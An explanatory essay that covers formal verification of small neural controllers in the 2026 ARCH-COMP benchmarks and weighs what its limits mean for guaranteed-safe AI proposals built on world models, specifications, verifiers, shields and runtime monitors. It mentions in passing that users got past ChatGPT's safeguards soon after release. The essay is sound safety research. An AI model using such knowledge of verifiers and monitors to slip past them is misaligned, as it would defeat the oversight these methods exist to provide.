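# What the difficulty of verifying small neural controllers implies for guaranteed-safe AI

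## The question, and what guaranteed-safe AI proposals promise

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has some property in every case within a stated range, whereas testing covers only the cases that somebody tried. Engineers have long applied formal verification to aircraft controllers and railway systems, and in recent years researchers have also applied it to neural networks that control physical machines. Current tools can prove safety properties of some small networks that control simple systems, but they fail on others that have a few hundred neurons and control a system whose state is fully described by four numbers.

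Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee, including systems that are more capable than people and act in the open world. An obvious objection is that if verifying small neural controllers is this hard, guaranteeing the safety of these much larger systems looks hopeless. The strength of this objection depends on what someone must prove and about which object, so it helps to begin with a case where the proof succeeds.

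### A cruise controller and its proof

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a set speed and slows it when the car ahead gets too close. A neural version is one of twelve benchmark problems in a yearly competition for verification tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results in full.

Control engineers call the physical system under control the *plant*. Here the plant is two cars on a straight road, each with a position, a speed and an acceleration, so six numbers fix its state. Equations describe how those numbers change. Position changes at the rate of the speed, speed at the rate of the acceleration, and acceleration follows the commanded value with a lag, minus a little for air drag:

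rate of change of *a* = −2*a* + 2*c* − 0.0001*v*²

where *a* is acceleration, *c* the command and *v* the speed. The *policy*, or controller, is the function that turns observations into actions. In this case it is a network of five layers with 20 neurons each. Ten times a second it takes in the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the difference in speed, and it puts out an acceleration command. Policy and plant together form a *closed loop*: each command changes the car's motion, which changes the network's input a tenth of a second later.

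A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. For the cruise controller it is one inequality, which has to hold for five seconds after the lead car starts to brake:

distance ≥ 10 + 1.4 × own speed

At 30 metres per second, that means a gap of 52 metres. The proof must cover every starting gap from 79 to 100 metres and a range of 0.2 metres per second in each car's starting speed.

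Simulated runs can't settle this, because there are infinitely many starting states, so the tools work with sets of states instead. A tool takes the entire box of starting states and computes a range guaranteed to contain every command the network could give for any state in the box. It then applies the equations to the box and the range to compute a new box of states the cars could be in 0.1 seconds later. The tool repeats this procedure fifty times to cover five seconds.

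The *reachable set* is the set of all states the closed loop can reach from the starting set. Tools can seldom compute it exactly, so they compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains the reachable set and may be larger. If no state in the over-approximation breaks the inequality, the cars are safe from every start. If some states do break it, the result is inconclusive, because those states may be unreachable. Any unreachable states in the over-approximation also feed into the next step, where the excess can grow. This is a large part of why closed loops are harder to verify than single passes through a network.

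All four tools in the 2026 competition proved the cruise controller safe, and the slowest took just over three seconds. One of the tools treated the network as acting continuously rather than ten times a second.

They proved a theorem about the equations. It assumes that the lead car brakes with a command of exactly −2, that the sensors report the true distance, and that the software in the car matches the network that the tool analysed. Every guarantee depends on a *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold, including models, specifications, checkers, hardware and sensors.

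Cruise control is also one of the easy benchmarks. No network in the 2026 competition had more than a thousand neurons, and a spacecraft docking problem with four state variables went unsolved. The networks people deploy, or want to deploy, are far bigger. The *verification gap* is the difference between those networks and the ones anyone can formally verify.

### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

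The term "guaranteed safe AI" comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by seventeen researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The first author, David Dalrymple, wrote it while at ARIA, a British public research funder with a programme along the same lines.

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI argue that testing is not enough to show that a system is safe. They point out that OpenAI evaluated its models for months, yet users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release. They want AI safety to improve as bridge safety did. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They think AI developers should likewise have to quantify the risk, rather than report only that they found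 no faults.

Three components produce the number. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a proof, or a sound bound, that the specification holds relative to the world model. In the cruise control example, the car equations are the world model and the reachability tool is the verifier, so the framework generalises something that already exists on a small scale. The framework includes a world model because people care about outcomes, and without one a specification can only relate inputs to outputs.

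Dalrymple and colleagues attach three conditions to their definition. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee. The world model must cover all potential future effects of the AI that bear on the specification, over-approximating them where feasible. This last condition is very demanding. Six numbers cover the relevant effects when the specification concerns the gap between two cars, but nobody knows everything the model would have to include for "no human comes to harm."

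An appendix gives the formal version:

- A policy π takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
- A world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and observation.
- A specification ψ assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model.
- A verifier *V* takes π and *m* and returns a set of values between 0 and 1 as its estimate of ψ(π, *m*).

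The system counts as guaranteed safe if *V*(π, *m*) lies within some permissible set.

The world model is defined using a set of probability distributions, which can express ignorance as well as chance. A single distribution can represent a driver ahead who brakes hard one time in a hundred. With a set, the model can allow the driver to brake at any rate up to the car's limit, without assigning probabilities to those rates, and the proof has to hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to handle human behaviour this way because an accurate, readable model of a person is probably unavailable. The verifier's answer is a set for a similar reason. The answer is 1 if a reachability tool succeeds on the cruise controller, but if the tool fails, the answer is the whole interval from 0 to 1, which rules nothing out.

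The guarantee can be weaker than a proof of perfect safety. Nora Ammann, one of the seventeen authors, distinguishes three kinds of proof in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A plain proof might establish that two subsystems never run at the same time. A proof of a sound bound might establish that the chance of a temperature passing 15 degrees is at most 1%. A proof of convergence is weaker because it establishes only that an estimate of the risk would become correct with unlimited computation. Until then, the estimate may omit some way the system could fail. So a system can satisfy the definition and still have a known, non-zero probability of disaster. The specification determines whether that probability is low enough.

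Errors in the world model lower the number further. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At one error per thousand steps, the guaranteed probability is about 95% over the cruise controller's fifty steps, but practically zero over an hour of driving, which is 36,000 steps. Keeping it at 99% for an hour requires ε to be below about three in ten million. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI might run only for a limited period before it needs fresh verification, and that a monitor should watch for signs that the model has gone wrong and hand over to a trusted backup system.

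The proof could be about the AI itself or about its outputs. The formal definition has a verifier that takes the policy as input. But in the main text Dalrymple and colleagues write of proving that "the AI (or the AI's output)" satisfies the specification, and they call it a core feature that the verifier must approve any output before it reaches the world. Ammann also describes the AI's outputs as passing through the three components.

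Proving that a policy is safe is very different from proving that one of its outputs is safe. A proof about a policy has to cover every situation the policy will ever meet. Output proofs deal with one program or plan at a time, so the network that produced it can be of any size and completely opaque. However, every output then needs its own proof, soon enough to be useful, and if the proof fails, the user has no verified output. Much of the disagreement over guaranteed-safe AI arises because people have different kinds of proof in mind.

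The paper's eight example applications cover a similarly wide range. At one end is translating code between programming languages, where the specification requires that both programs do the same thing and that the new one lack certain classes of security holes. At the other is a "climate agent" that designs geoengineering schemes, where the specification requires a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem. Programmers could write the first specification formally today, while the second is still only an aspiration.

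### Three scales

For each component Dalrymple and colleagues give a scale of how much safety an approach would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess the system | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, checked against human-made ones | Natural-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
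| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly abstract the laws of physics | Logical formulas with neural components for some human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts that humans have audited | Automated search that also uses internal states |
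| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input in unlimited time |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Full coverage in the limit, with search guided by internal states |
| 8 | | | The same, with a bound on coverage after finite time |
| 9–10 | | | Formal proof |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. Convergence proofs, which Ammann places at levels 6 and 7, fit the wording of the definition but fall short of a strong guarantee. Automated red-teaming, in which one program searches for inputs that make another misbehave, is at level 4. Finding a formal proof usually takes more effort than anything else on the list, but checking one takes little. A few hundred lines of human-written code can do it, so people need to understand only the checker, not the proof.

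On these scales, the cruise controller's verifier belongs at the top, and its specification is at level 3 because it is one hand-written rule for one limited property. Its world model is harder to place, but is probably closer to level 3 as well. Dalrymple and colleagues put manually built models at level 4 or 5, which seems generous for car equations with a single drag constant that nobody has derived from physics. So even a showcase of neural verification combines a very strong proof with a modest world model and specification. Dalrymple and colleagues allow such mixtures, and expect real systems to have rigorous models of their own sensors and much looser ones of the social world.

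Specifications quickly become harder to write and verify further up the specification scale. Suppose the aim is a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on remote facts about the person and the world, so the specification needs an enormous world model. It could instead forbid only advice that the AI itself believes to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. A measurable proxy for harm is another option, but a proxy tends to stop tracking harm once somebody optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

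An appendix to Dalrymple and colleagues' paper offers a causal definition of harm. An event causes harm if it brings about an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have brought about a better outcome. The definition is precise, but someone still has to supply the values of the outcomes and the default. Dalrymple and colleagues also write that implementing the definition in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

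### The sceptical argument

The case against the whole enterprise, as it starts from small controllers, runs like this:

1. Tools struggle to verify small neural policies, even on plants with known equations and against specifications that fit on one line.
2. Capable AI agents are vastly larger than those policies, and verification gets harder with size.
3. The environments in which such agents act have no known equations.
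4. The specifications that people want for such agents, like "cause no harm", are vague.
5. A guarantee for a capable agent requires a proof about the agent's own network, acting in that environment, against such a specification.

Therefore, guarantees for capable agents are out of reach.

People who make this argument tend not to state premise 5, which connects the small case to the large one. Difficulty with an easy task is evidence about a hard task only if the hard task includes the easy one. If we can get a guarantee for a capable agent without proving anything about its network, then the record on verifying small controllers is much less direct evidence about that guarantee.

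The other premises have real support. The cruise controller has roughly 1,800 adjustable weights. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, observes in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a very small language model has a few billion, far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. That is more than a million times as many as the cruise controller has. Sasaki and colleagues add that verifying a neural network, even without the system it controls, is an NP-complete problem, so every known method can need time that grows exponentially with the network's size in the worst case. Hatfield-Dodds also worries that a proof that treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers describes a different system from the one that actually runs.

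In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, data on initial conditions would be inadequate. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI concede that specifications are vague. Dalrymple and colleagues, for example, call harm a vague predicate, with edge cases on which people disagree.

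The conclusion is still a strong claim. "Out of reach" means much more than "harder than the small case", and the premises don't cover how fast tools improve or how much of the proof work AI systems could take over.

### Which premise each reply denies

Only one of the five main replies disputes the evidence from small controllers. The other four are compatible with every failure in the competition results, because they involve proving something different.

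The reply that does dispute premise 1, that small policies are hard to verify, is that proofs can take much less computation. Reachability tools have to trace sets of states, step by step, through a network that may never have been trained to make proofs easier. One alternative is to train the controller together with a *certificate*, a mathematical object that proves the desired property once it has been checked. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which behaves like energy in a system with friction. If it decreases along every path, the system has to settle down. A checker can confirm the decrease state by state, without following any path for fifty steps. This method helps with premise 2 only to the extent that it keeps working on bigger networks, and it doesn't address the premises about missing equations and vague specifications.

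A *shield* is a checked component that passes the policy's action if it is safe and otherwise replaces it. The proof is then about the shield and the plant, so the policy can be any size. This reply therefore denies premise 5, that the proof must be about the agent's own network, and weakens the objection about size. Ammann describes a variant in which an advanced controller stays in control only while a conservative backup could still return the system to safety, so the verifier has to look only a couple of steps ahead. But a shield needs a model of the plant to tell which actions are safe, so the sceptic's objection still holds where there are no equations for the plant.

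Proponents of world models dispute that a guarantee needs the true equations. They claim it needs only a model that soundly over-approximates them, whatever they are. In Ammann's example, a model predicts that a temperature will stay below 50. That prediction can be correct without being exact, and it may be all that the specification requires. This approach applies the idea behind reachability tools to the world instead of the network, and it has the same drawback. The looser the model, the fewer useful actions anyone can prove safe with it.

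Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be so, but it shows only that such a model can exist inside an AI, and a verifier needs one that people can inspect and trust. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that relying on a world model just replaces the problem of showing that the AI is safe with the problem of showing that the model matches reality.

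Another response to the missing equations is to shrink the relevant environment. A *restricted interface* is a fixed, enforced set of actions and data flows through which an AI system may affect anything outside it. If a language-model agent can act only through a dozen software tools, the world model has to describe only those tools. The specification also gets easier, since a rule such as "no text from the private files goes to an outside address" is about data flows and can be exact. This response therefore works against both premise 3 and premise 4, but it does so by changing what people ask for. An agent that obeys every such rule can still send a permitted message that does a great deal of damage.

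Finally, the proof can be about what the AI produces. An AI system writes a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, and a small checker accepts or rejects the pair. Nobody has to trust the AI or look inside it, which directly contradicts premise 5. The vagueness in premise 4 is also often much less of a problem in fields like software and hardware design, where engineers can state many of the properties they want formally. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to build verified software. He doubts that it can replace work on the safety of general systems, because he expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit software at the tasks machine learning does best, and the risks from those systems would remain.

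## Small neural controllers in the 2026 verification competition

On 3 July 2026, Sasaki and colleagues published the latest results of the competition that includes the cruise controller. The results support the sceptic's first premise, that tools struggle to verify small neural policies. They give weaker support to the second premise, that verification gets harder with size, because the number of neurons predicts the outcomes poorly. The unsolved spacecraft docking problem has four state variables and a network of 512 neurons. The two tools that failed on it each verified a unicycle problem with four state variables and a network of 500 neurons in about eight seconds.

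### A loop worked by hand

All four tools in the competition use reachability analysis, the method that proved the cruise controller safe: bound the network's commands over a set of states, push both through the plant's equations, and repeat. The unreachable states that creep in along the way are easiest to see in a system with one state variable and a controller so simple that it needs no network:

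next *x* = *x* + *u*, with *u* = −0.5*x*

The controller always commands a move halfway back to zero, so *x* halves at every step. If *x* starts somewhere in [−0.1, 0.1], the interval of possible values shrinks from a width of 0.2 to about 0.0002 in ten steps.

Now suppose a tool bounds *u* separately from *x*. When *x* is between −0.1 and 0.1, *u* is between −0.05 and 0.05. Adding the two ranges gives [−0.15, 0.15], where the upper end comes from pairing *x* = 0.1 with *u* = 0.05. That pair is impossible, because the controller commands −0.05 when *x* is 0.1. But the tool can't rule it out after replacing the controller with a range, so the computed width grows by half at every step.

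| Step | True width | Width with *u* bounded separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 11.5 |

If the specification required *x* to stay between −1 and 1, this tool's proof would fail at the sixth step, even though the real system never leaves its starting interval. The error comes entirely from treating *u* as independent of *x*. A better analysis of the controller wouldn't help, because the range for *u* was already as tight as possible.

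### Keeping the dependence

The remedy is to keep *u* as a function of *x*. Substituting −0.5*x* for *u* gives next *x* = 0.5*x*, which is exact. Real networks aren't linear, so a tool encloses the network between two linear functions of its input. Suppose it can prove only that *u* lies within 0.01 of −0.5*x*. Each new width is then half the old width plus 0.02, so the width settles at about 0.04 instead of growing without bound. The set is still a large overestimate, but it stays small enough for most purposes.

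The neurons determine how close together the two linear functions can be. Most of the competition's networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. If a neuron's input is positive for every state in the set, or negative for every state, the neuron is linear there and adds no error. If the input can have either sign, the tool has to enclose a bent line between straight ones. A wider set of states leaves more neurons with inputs of either sign, which loosens the bounds on the command and widens the next set. The computed set can therefore stay small for many steps and then grow rapidly.

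Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, distinguish *concrete* reachability, which draws a fresh box at each step and drops the dependence, from *symbolic* reachability, which carries linear bounds in terms of the starting state from one step to the next. Their own tool, CLIPPER, uses the cheap concrete method by default and turns to the symbolic one at steps where the check fails. The competition tools have various ways to keep some of the dependence:

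- CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, describes sets with polynomials in shared variables, so that a state and the command it leads to can stay tied together.
- CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant, which are polynomials with an error interval attached.
- JuliaReach, from a group in Denmark, Mexico and Uruguay, also uses Taylor models for the plant.
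- immrax, from Georgia Tech, combines interval calculations or polytopes with linear bounds on the network.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a 2026 survey, reports that early tools for verifying closed loops often had large over-approximation errors.

The shape a tool uses to represent the reachable set also matters. An upright box around a square turned by 45 degrees has sides 41% longer than the square's, and the tool has to treat the box's empty corners as reachable. Akinwande and colleagues think this is probably why CLIPPER, which reports its sets as boxes, is slower than CORA on vehicles that turn.

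A tool can also split the starting set and analyse each part on its own. In the toy loop with *u* bounded separately, 58 equal parts bring the combined width after ten steps back under 0.2. This is practical in one dimension, but the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Splitting the range of each of 12 state variables into only four parts produces 4¹² boxes, or about 16.8 million, and each must be analysed over the whole horizon.

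### The results

"Verified" means that the tool proved the specification for every starting state, "violated" means that it found a run that breaks the specification, and "undecided" means that it did neither. Network size in the table is the number of hidden neurons. Sasaki and colleagues don't give network sizes for the double pendulum or the cart-pole. Some of the other sizes come from Akinwande and colleagues, who ran most of the same benchmarks.

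| Benchmark | State variables | Neurons | Horizon | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 5 s, 50 steps | Verified by all four tools |
| Cart with a rotating weight, staying in bounds | 4 | 300 | 20 s, 20 steps | Verified by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach |
| The same cart, reaching a target (two controllers) | 4 | 60 each | 5 s, 10 steps | Verified by all four tools |
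| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 10 s, 50 steps | Verified by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach |
| VerticalCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | 3, plus the last advisory | Nine networks of 100 | 10 s, 10 steps | Three of eight cases verified, five violated |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 50 | 1 s, 20 steps | Verified by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach; violated in immrax's version |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | Not stated | 1 s, 20 steps | Verified by CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach; CORA undecided |
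| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | Not stated | 0.4 s, 20 steps | Violated |
| Airplane | 12 | 220 | 2 s, 20 steps | Violated |
| Attitude control | 6 | 192 | 3 s, 30 steps | Verified by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach; violated in immrax's version |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 5 s, 50 steps | Verified by CORA and CROWN-Reach; JuliaReach undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 s, 40 steps | CORA and JuliaReach undecided; no result from the others |
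| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 128 | 6 s, 30 steps | Verified by CORA and CROWN-Reach; JuliaReach failed |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 128 | 6 s, 30 steps | Verified by all four tools |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Not stated | 10 s, 500 steps | Verified by CORA for a smaller starting set |

At least one tool reached a definite answer on ten of the twelve benchmarks. The exceptions are docking and the cart-pole.

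These tools already fail on networks with fewer than a thousand neurons. As the third column shows, most of the networks have 300 neurons or fewer, and the largest has 512. The nine VerticalCAS networks have 900 in total.

The quadrotor is the largest system that any tool verified. CORA verified it in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds, nearly an hour, after splitting the starting set into 1,024 parts, with eight divisions along each of the three position axes and two along one velocity. The number of parts stays manageable because six of the twelve state variables start at exactly zero. JuliaReach could prove the result only after shrinking the starting ranges a hundredfold, from ±0.4 to ±0.004. All three tools analyzed the same network and plant, so one tool's failure or long running time is weak evidence that a problem is inherently hard.

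In VerticalCAS, networks choose one of nine vertical advisories every second for an aircraft that starts about 130 feet above another and is descending. The aircraft must stay at least 100 feet above or below the other for ten seconds. The full specification covers any acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools fixed the acceleration at either the middle of the allowed range or whatever value brings the two aircraft closest. With four descent rates, that makes eight cases. The tools found real violations in five of them, each in well under a second.

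The two fastest descents fail under both pilot rules, and the benchmark's equations show that no network could have passed them. If the aircraft starts 129 feet above the other and descends at 25.5 feet per second, the hardest climb the rules allow still leaves it just under 100 feet above after two seconds. The fault in those cases is in the starting conditions, and a search for a proof can expose that kind of mistake as well as a bad controller.

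The cart-pole controller must balance a pole on a moving cart. After eight seconds, the pole must be within 0.001 of upright and the cart within 0.001 of the middle of the rail. The controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds, so the proof has to cover 500 passes through the network. CORA verified it in 227 seconds with the starting range of each of the four variables cut to 40% of its length, which leaves about 2.6% of the original starting set.

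On the docking benchmark, CORA ran for 95 seconds and JuliaReach for 7.5 without either reaching a verdict. Sasaki and colleagues blame the specification, a speed limit that changes with distance and so has a curved boundary. That can't be the whole explanation, because the CORA team found that the reachable set explodes over time even though simulated runs look stable, and the specification doesn't affect how fast the set grows. JuliaReach also proved the same speed limit after its team halved the range of starting velocities. This shrank the starting set and also lowered the fastest starting speeds from within 2% of the limit to about half of it, so it is hard to tell which effect helped more.

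### How much depends on the model of time

For some benchmarks, the verdict on the same network depended on how the controller's timing was modeled. The benchmark controllers issue a command at fixed intervals and hold it in between. immrax can't represent this, so its team modeled the controllers as responding continuously. Under that model, the single pendulum and attitude control benchmarks violate their specifications, but the other three tools proved that both meet them when commands are held.

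Akinwande and colleagues changed the model in another way, replacing the continuous equations with a simple step-by-step approximation that the competition's organisers also define. In that version, both controllers that steer the cart to a target miss it on some simulated runs, and the single pendulum also fails. Tools had verified all three in continuous time. The quadrotor became undecided for every tool that could handle it, including CORA.

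These plants have at most a dozen state variables, and everybody agrees on their equations, yet whether a controller counts as safe can depend on how a fraction of a second is treated. Guaranteed-safe AI proposals define safety relative to a world model, so they have the same sensitivity. A sound over-approximation of the world would have to allow for every plausible treatment of such details.

### The 2025 results

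*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers the same twelve benchmarks, run on the same hardware, so its results are directly comparable with those from 2026. Five tools took part in 2025. The fifth, NNV from Vanderbilt University, didn't return in 2026.

NNV did not resolve the docking benchmark. Docking is missing from its list of results, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues explain that all the missing benchmarks came out unknown because the method was too conservative. CORA and JuliaReach did not resolve docking at the time either. NNV was also slower on much of what it solved. It took 27 seconds on the cruise controller and split the single pendulum's starting set into 1,400 parts.

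For the four tools that returned, the verified, violated and undecided cases barely changed. The biggest improvement was in JuliaReach's speed. Its time fell from 40 minutes to 14 for the double pendulum, and from 232 seconds to 66 for checking that the cart stays in bounds. Those gains came from rewriting software libraries. The previous year was similar, with one newly verified case.

Progress outside the competition has been somewhat better. CLIPPER, from September 2026, computed results for 10 of the 12 instances that Akinwande and colleagues tested, against eight for CORA, and it verified the cruise controller in half a second. But it failed on docking and on the quadrotor. Two years of work on a fixed set of small problems have arguably added very little to what these tools can verify, though four or five teams tuning their tools on twelve problems is too small a sample to show a general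 trend.

### What makes a loop hard

Most of the benchmarks differ in several ways at once, so the competition can't cleanly measure how much each source of difficulty contributes. The closest thing to a controlled experiment is the navigation task, which the organisers included to compare training methods. A robot has to drive around an obstacle to a goal. The task has two controllers with 128 neurons each. The plant, starting set and horizon are the same for both, and only the weights differ. One controller was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which updates the weights using individual states. The other was trained with a method that represents uncertainty about the state as a set and updates the weights using the whole set.

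CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller, with repeated splitting of the starting set, and 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. CROWN-Reach used 640 parts for the standard controller and 25 for the robust one, and JuliaReach could verify only the robust one. In the step-by-step version, CORA took 265 seconds for the standard controller and 7.4 seconds for the robust one. A 180-fold difference in verification time between networks of the same size is a strong sign that training matters, but it comes from one pair of networks on one easy task, and Sasaki and colleagues don't report what the robust controller gives up in performance. Robust controllers can also be incorrect. The "more robust" double pendulum controller violates its specification, although that specification is stricter than the one for the other double pendulum controller.

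In a second demonstration, on docking itself, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) replaced the competition's network with a different kind of learned controller. It compares each state variable with 161 thresholds and feeds the resulting bits through two layers of 1,024 small lookup tables. The thresholds divide the state space into cells, and the controller gives a single exact command within each cell. A reachability tool can therefore cut its boxes along the cell boundaries and read off the command, instead of bounding a network over a range of inputs.

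When the proof fails, Kresse and colleagues' method searches backwards for an earlier point where another command would have kept the system safe, and changes the command only in those cells. They trained three docking controllers, all with rewards close to that of the competition's network. One needed no repair, one needed changes in five cells, and the third needed changes in 3,309, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. Proof and repair together took between 15 and 65 minutes. The proofs cover a larger starting set than the competition's and follow the spacecraft until it docks, for more than 850 steps rather than the competition's 40.

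So a proof can handle the docking plant, the curved speed limit and the wide starting set. The competition's own network is still unverified, although it was safe in every simulation that Kresse and colleagues started from the larger set. The method scales poorly because it divides the state space into cells. With 161 thresholds per variable, four variables make about 690 million cells, and twelve would make more than 10²⁶. Kresse and colleagues call scaling to higher dimensions the most important remaining challenge.

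These cases also help to sort out the other suspected causes:

- **Network size.** The unicycle's 500 neurons caused little trouble, whereas the standard navigation controller has 128 and took minutes. The docking controllers of Kresse and colleagues have 2,048 lookup tables and were verifiable where 512 ordinary neurons were not. Within this range, size matters less than how the network behaves over a set of states. The range is too narrow to support any estimate for networks with billions of weights.
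- **State dimension.** CORA verified a quadrotor with 12 variables and failed on a spacecraft with four, so dimension alone doesn't decide the outcome. It does set the cost of splitting, and Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, name this curse of dimensionality as the weakness of reachability analysis.
- **Horizon.** The number of steps matters when error accumulates, as it probably does over the cart-pole's 500. If the loop shrinks the sets faster than the analysis widens them, as in the toy loop with the dependence kept, extra steps do little harm. The 850-step docking proofs are an example.
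- **Width of the starting set.** This has the most consistent effect. Shrinking the starting set was enough for JuliaReach on docking and on the quadrotor, and for CORA on the cart-pole. The unicycle, by contrast, starts in a box only 0.05 wide at a distance of about ten units from its goal.

An AI agent in the open world may start from an enormous variety of situations and keep acting for a long time. On this evidence, both are stronger reasons for scepticism about guaranteed-safe AI than the agent's neuron count. The training results weaken the case for scepticism, but they help only developers who are willing to choose a controller for its verifiability.

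### What NP-completeness implies

The sceptic can also appeal to theory, since verifying a neural network is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input in a given range makes the network's output violate a given property. A violating input is easy to check by running the network, but finding one, or showing that none exists, may be very hard. Each ReLU neuron whose input can be positive or negative can be on or off, so 100 such neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Because the problem is NP-complete, a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a vast family of other problems that look intractable. Almost all computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

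If they are right, no future tool will be fast and exact on every network. But this limit concerns the worst case. Particular networks may be easier to verify, and the two navigation controllers show how much the difficulty can vary between networks of the same size. The limit also doesn't rule out training a network to be easy to verify.

It also applies only to tools that must always give the right answer. A tool that may answer "undecided" can avoid the exponential search, and computing linear bounds on a network takes modest time. The difficulty for such a tool is staying precise. JuliaReach stopped without an answer on docking after 7.5 seconds because its sets had become too loose, and running the same analysis on a faster computer would only have made it stop sooner.

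The theoretical limits are even worse for closed loops. Kresse and colleagues point out that computing the exact reachable set is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden switches. No algorithm can do it in every case, even if the system contains no neural network. Tools still prove many such systems safe because they need only a tight enough over-approximation of the reachable set. Worst-case theorems are therefore a good reason to doubt that a universal verifier is possible, but a much weaker reason to doubt a guarantee for one system designed to be verified.

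### Larger networks in isolation

Researchers can verify bigger networks when they leave out the plant. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports on a sister competition for such *open-loop* problems. A typical task is to prove that an image classifier keeps giving the right label when noise slightly changes the pixels. CORA also entered that competition, on benchmarks that include classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two standard collections of small photographs.

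Several things make these tasks easier for their size. The tool passes through the network only once, so its error cannot feed back into the next step. The set of inputs is usually a small region around one example. Akinwande and colleagues add that the best open-loop tools can handle large networks because they compute bounds for many subproblems in parallel on graphics processors. CLIPPER is an attempt to bring the same technique to closed loops.

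The resulting theorem is also weaker, because it covers only images close to one photograph and leaves out what happens after the network gives its answer. For a controller, the equivalent would be proving that the car brakes when the gap is 60 metres, without proving that it stops in time.

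## Learned certificates for neural controllers

A certificate is a function of the state that must satisfy a few inequalities. If they hold everywhere in a region, the safety property holds for as long as the system runs, without the step-by-step analysis that reachability tools need. Finding such a function can be very hard, but an untrusted AI system can do the search if a separate program checks the result.

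In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis for the ARIA programme that she directs, Ammann writes that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". She backs learned certificates because they are far easier to check than to find. The published results only partly support this. Certificates remove the problem of long horizons, but checking one can still take days for a system with six state variables.

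### One inequality for all future time

In the toy loop, the controller halves *x* at every step. Let *V*(*x*) = *x*². One step later *V* is (0.5*x*)² = 0.25*x*², so it has fallen by 0.75*x*². This holds for every *x*, so it holds at every later step. Therefore *x* approaches zero and never gets further from zero than it started. A reachability tool would need another computation for each further step.

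*V* is a Lyapunov function for the toy loop. To state the general definition, write *f*(*x*) for the state one step after *x* under the controller. A Lyapunov function for a target state *x*\* satisfies three conditions throughout a region:

- *V*(*x*\*) = 0
- *V*(*x*) > 0 at every other state
- *V*(*f*(*x*)) − *V*(*x*) ≤ −κ*V*(*x*), for some fixed κ between 0 and 1

The last condition means *V* falls by at least a fixed fraction, κ, at every step. In the toy loop, κ is 0.75.

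The system must also stay inside the region, or the inequalities stop applying. Designers usually choose the region where *V* is below some level ρ. Since *V* only falls, a system that starts below ρ stays below it. The system converges to the target from every state in such a region, so the region is part of the target's *region of attraction*, the set of all states from which the system converges to the target.

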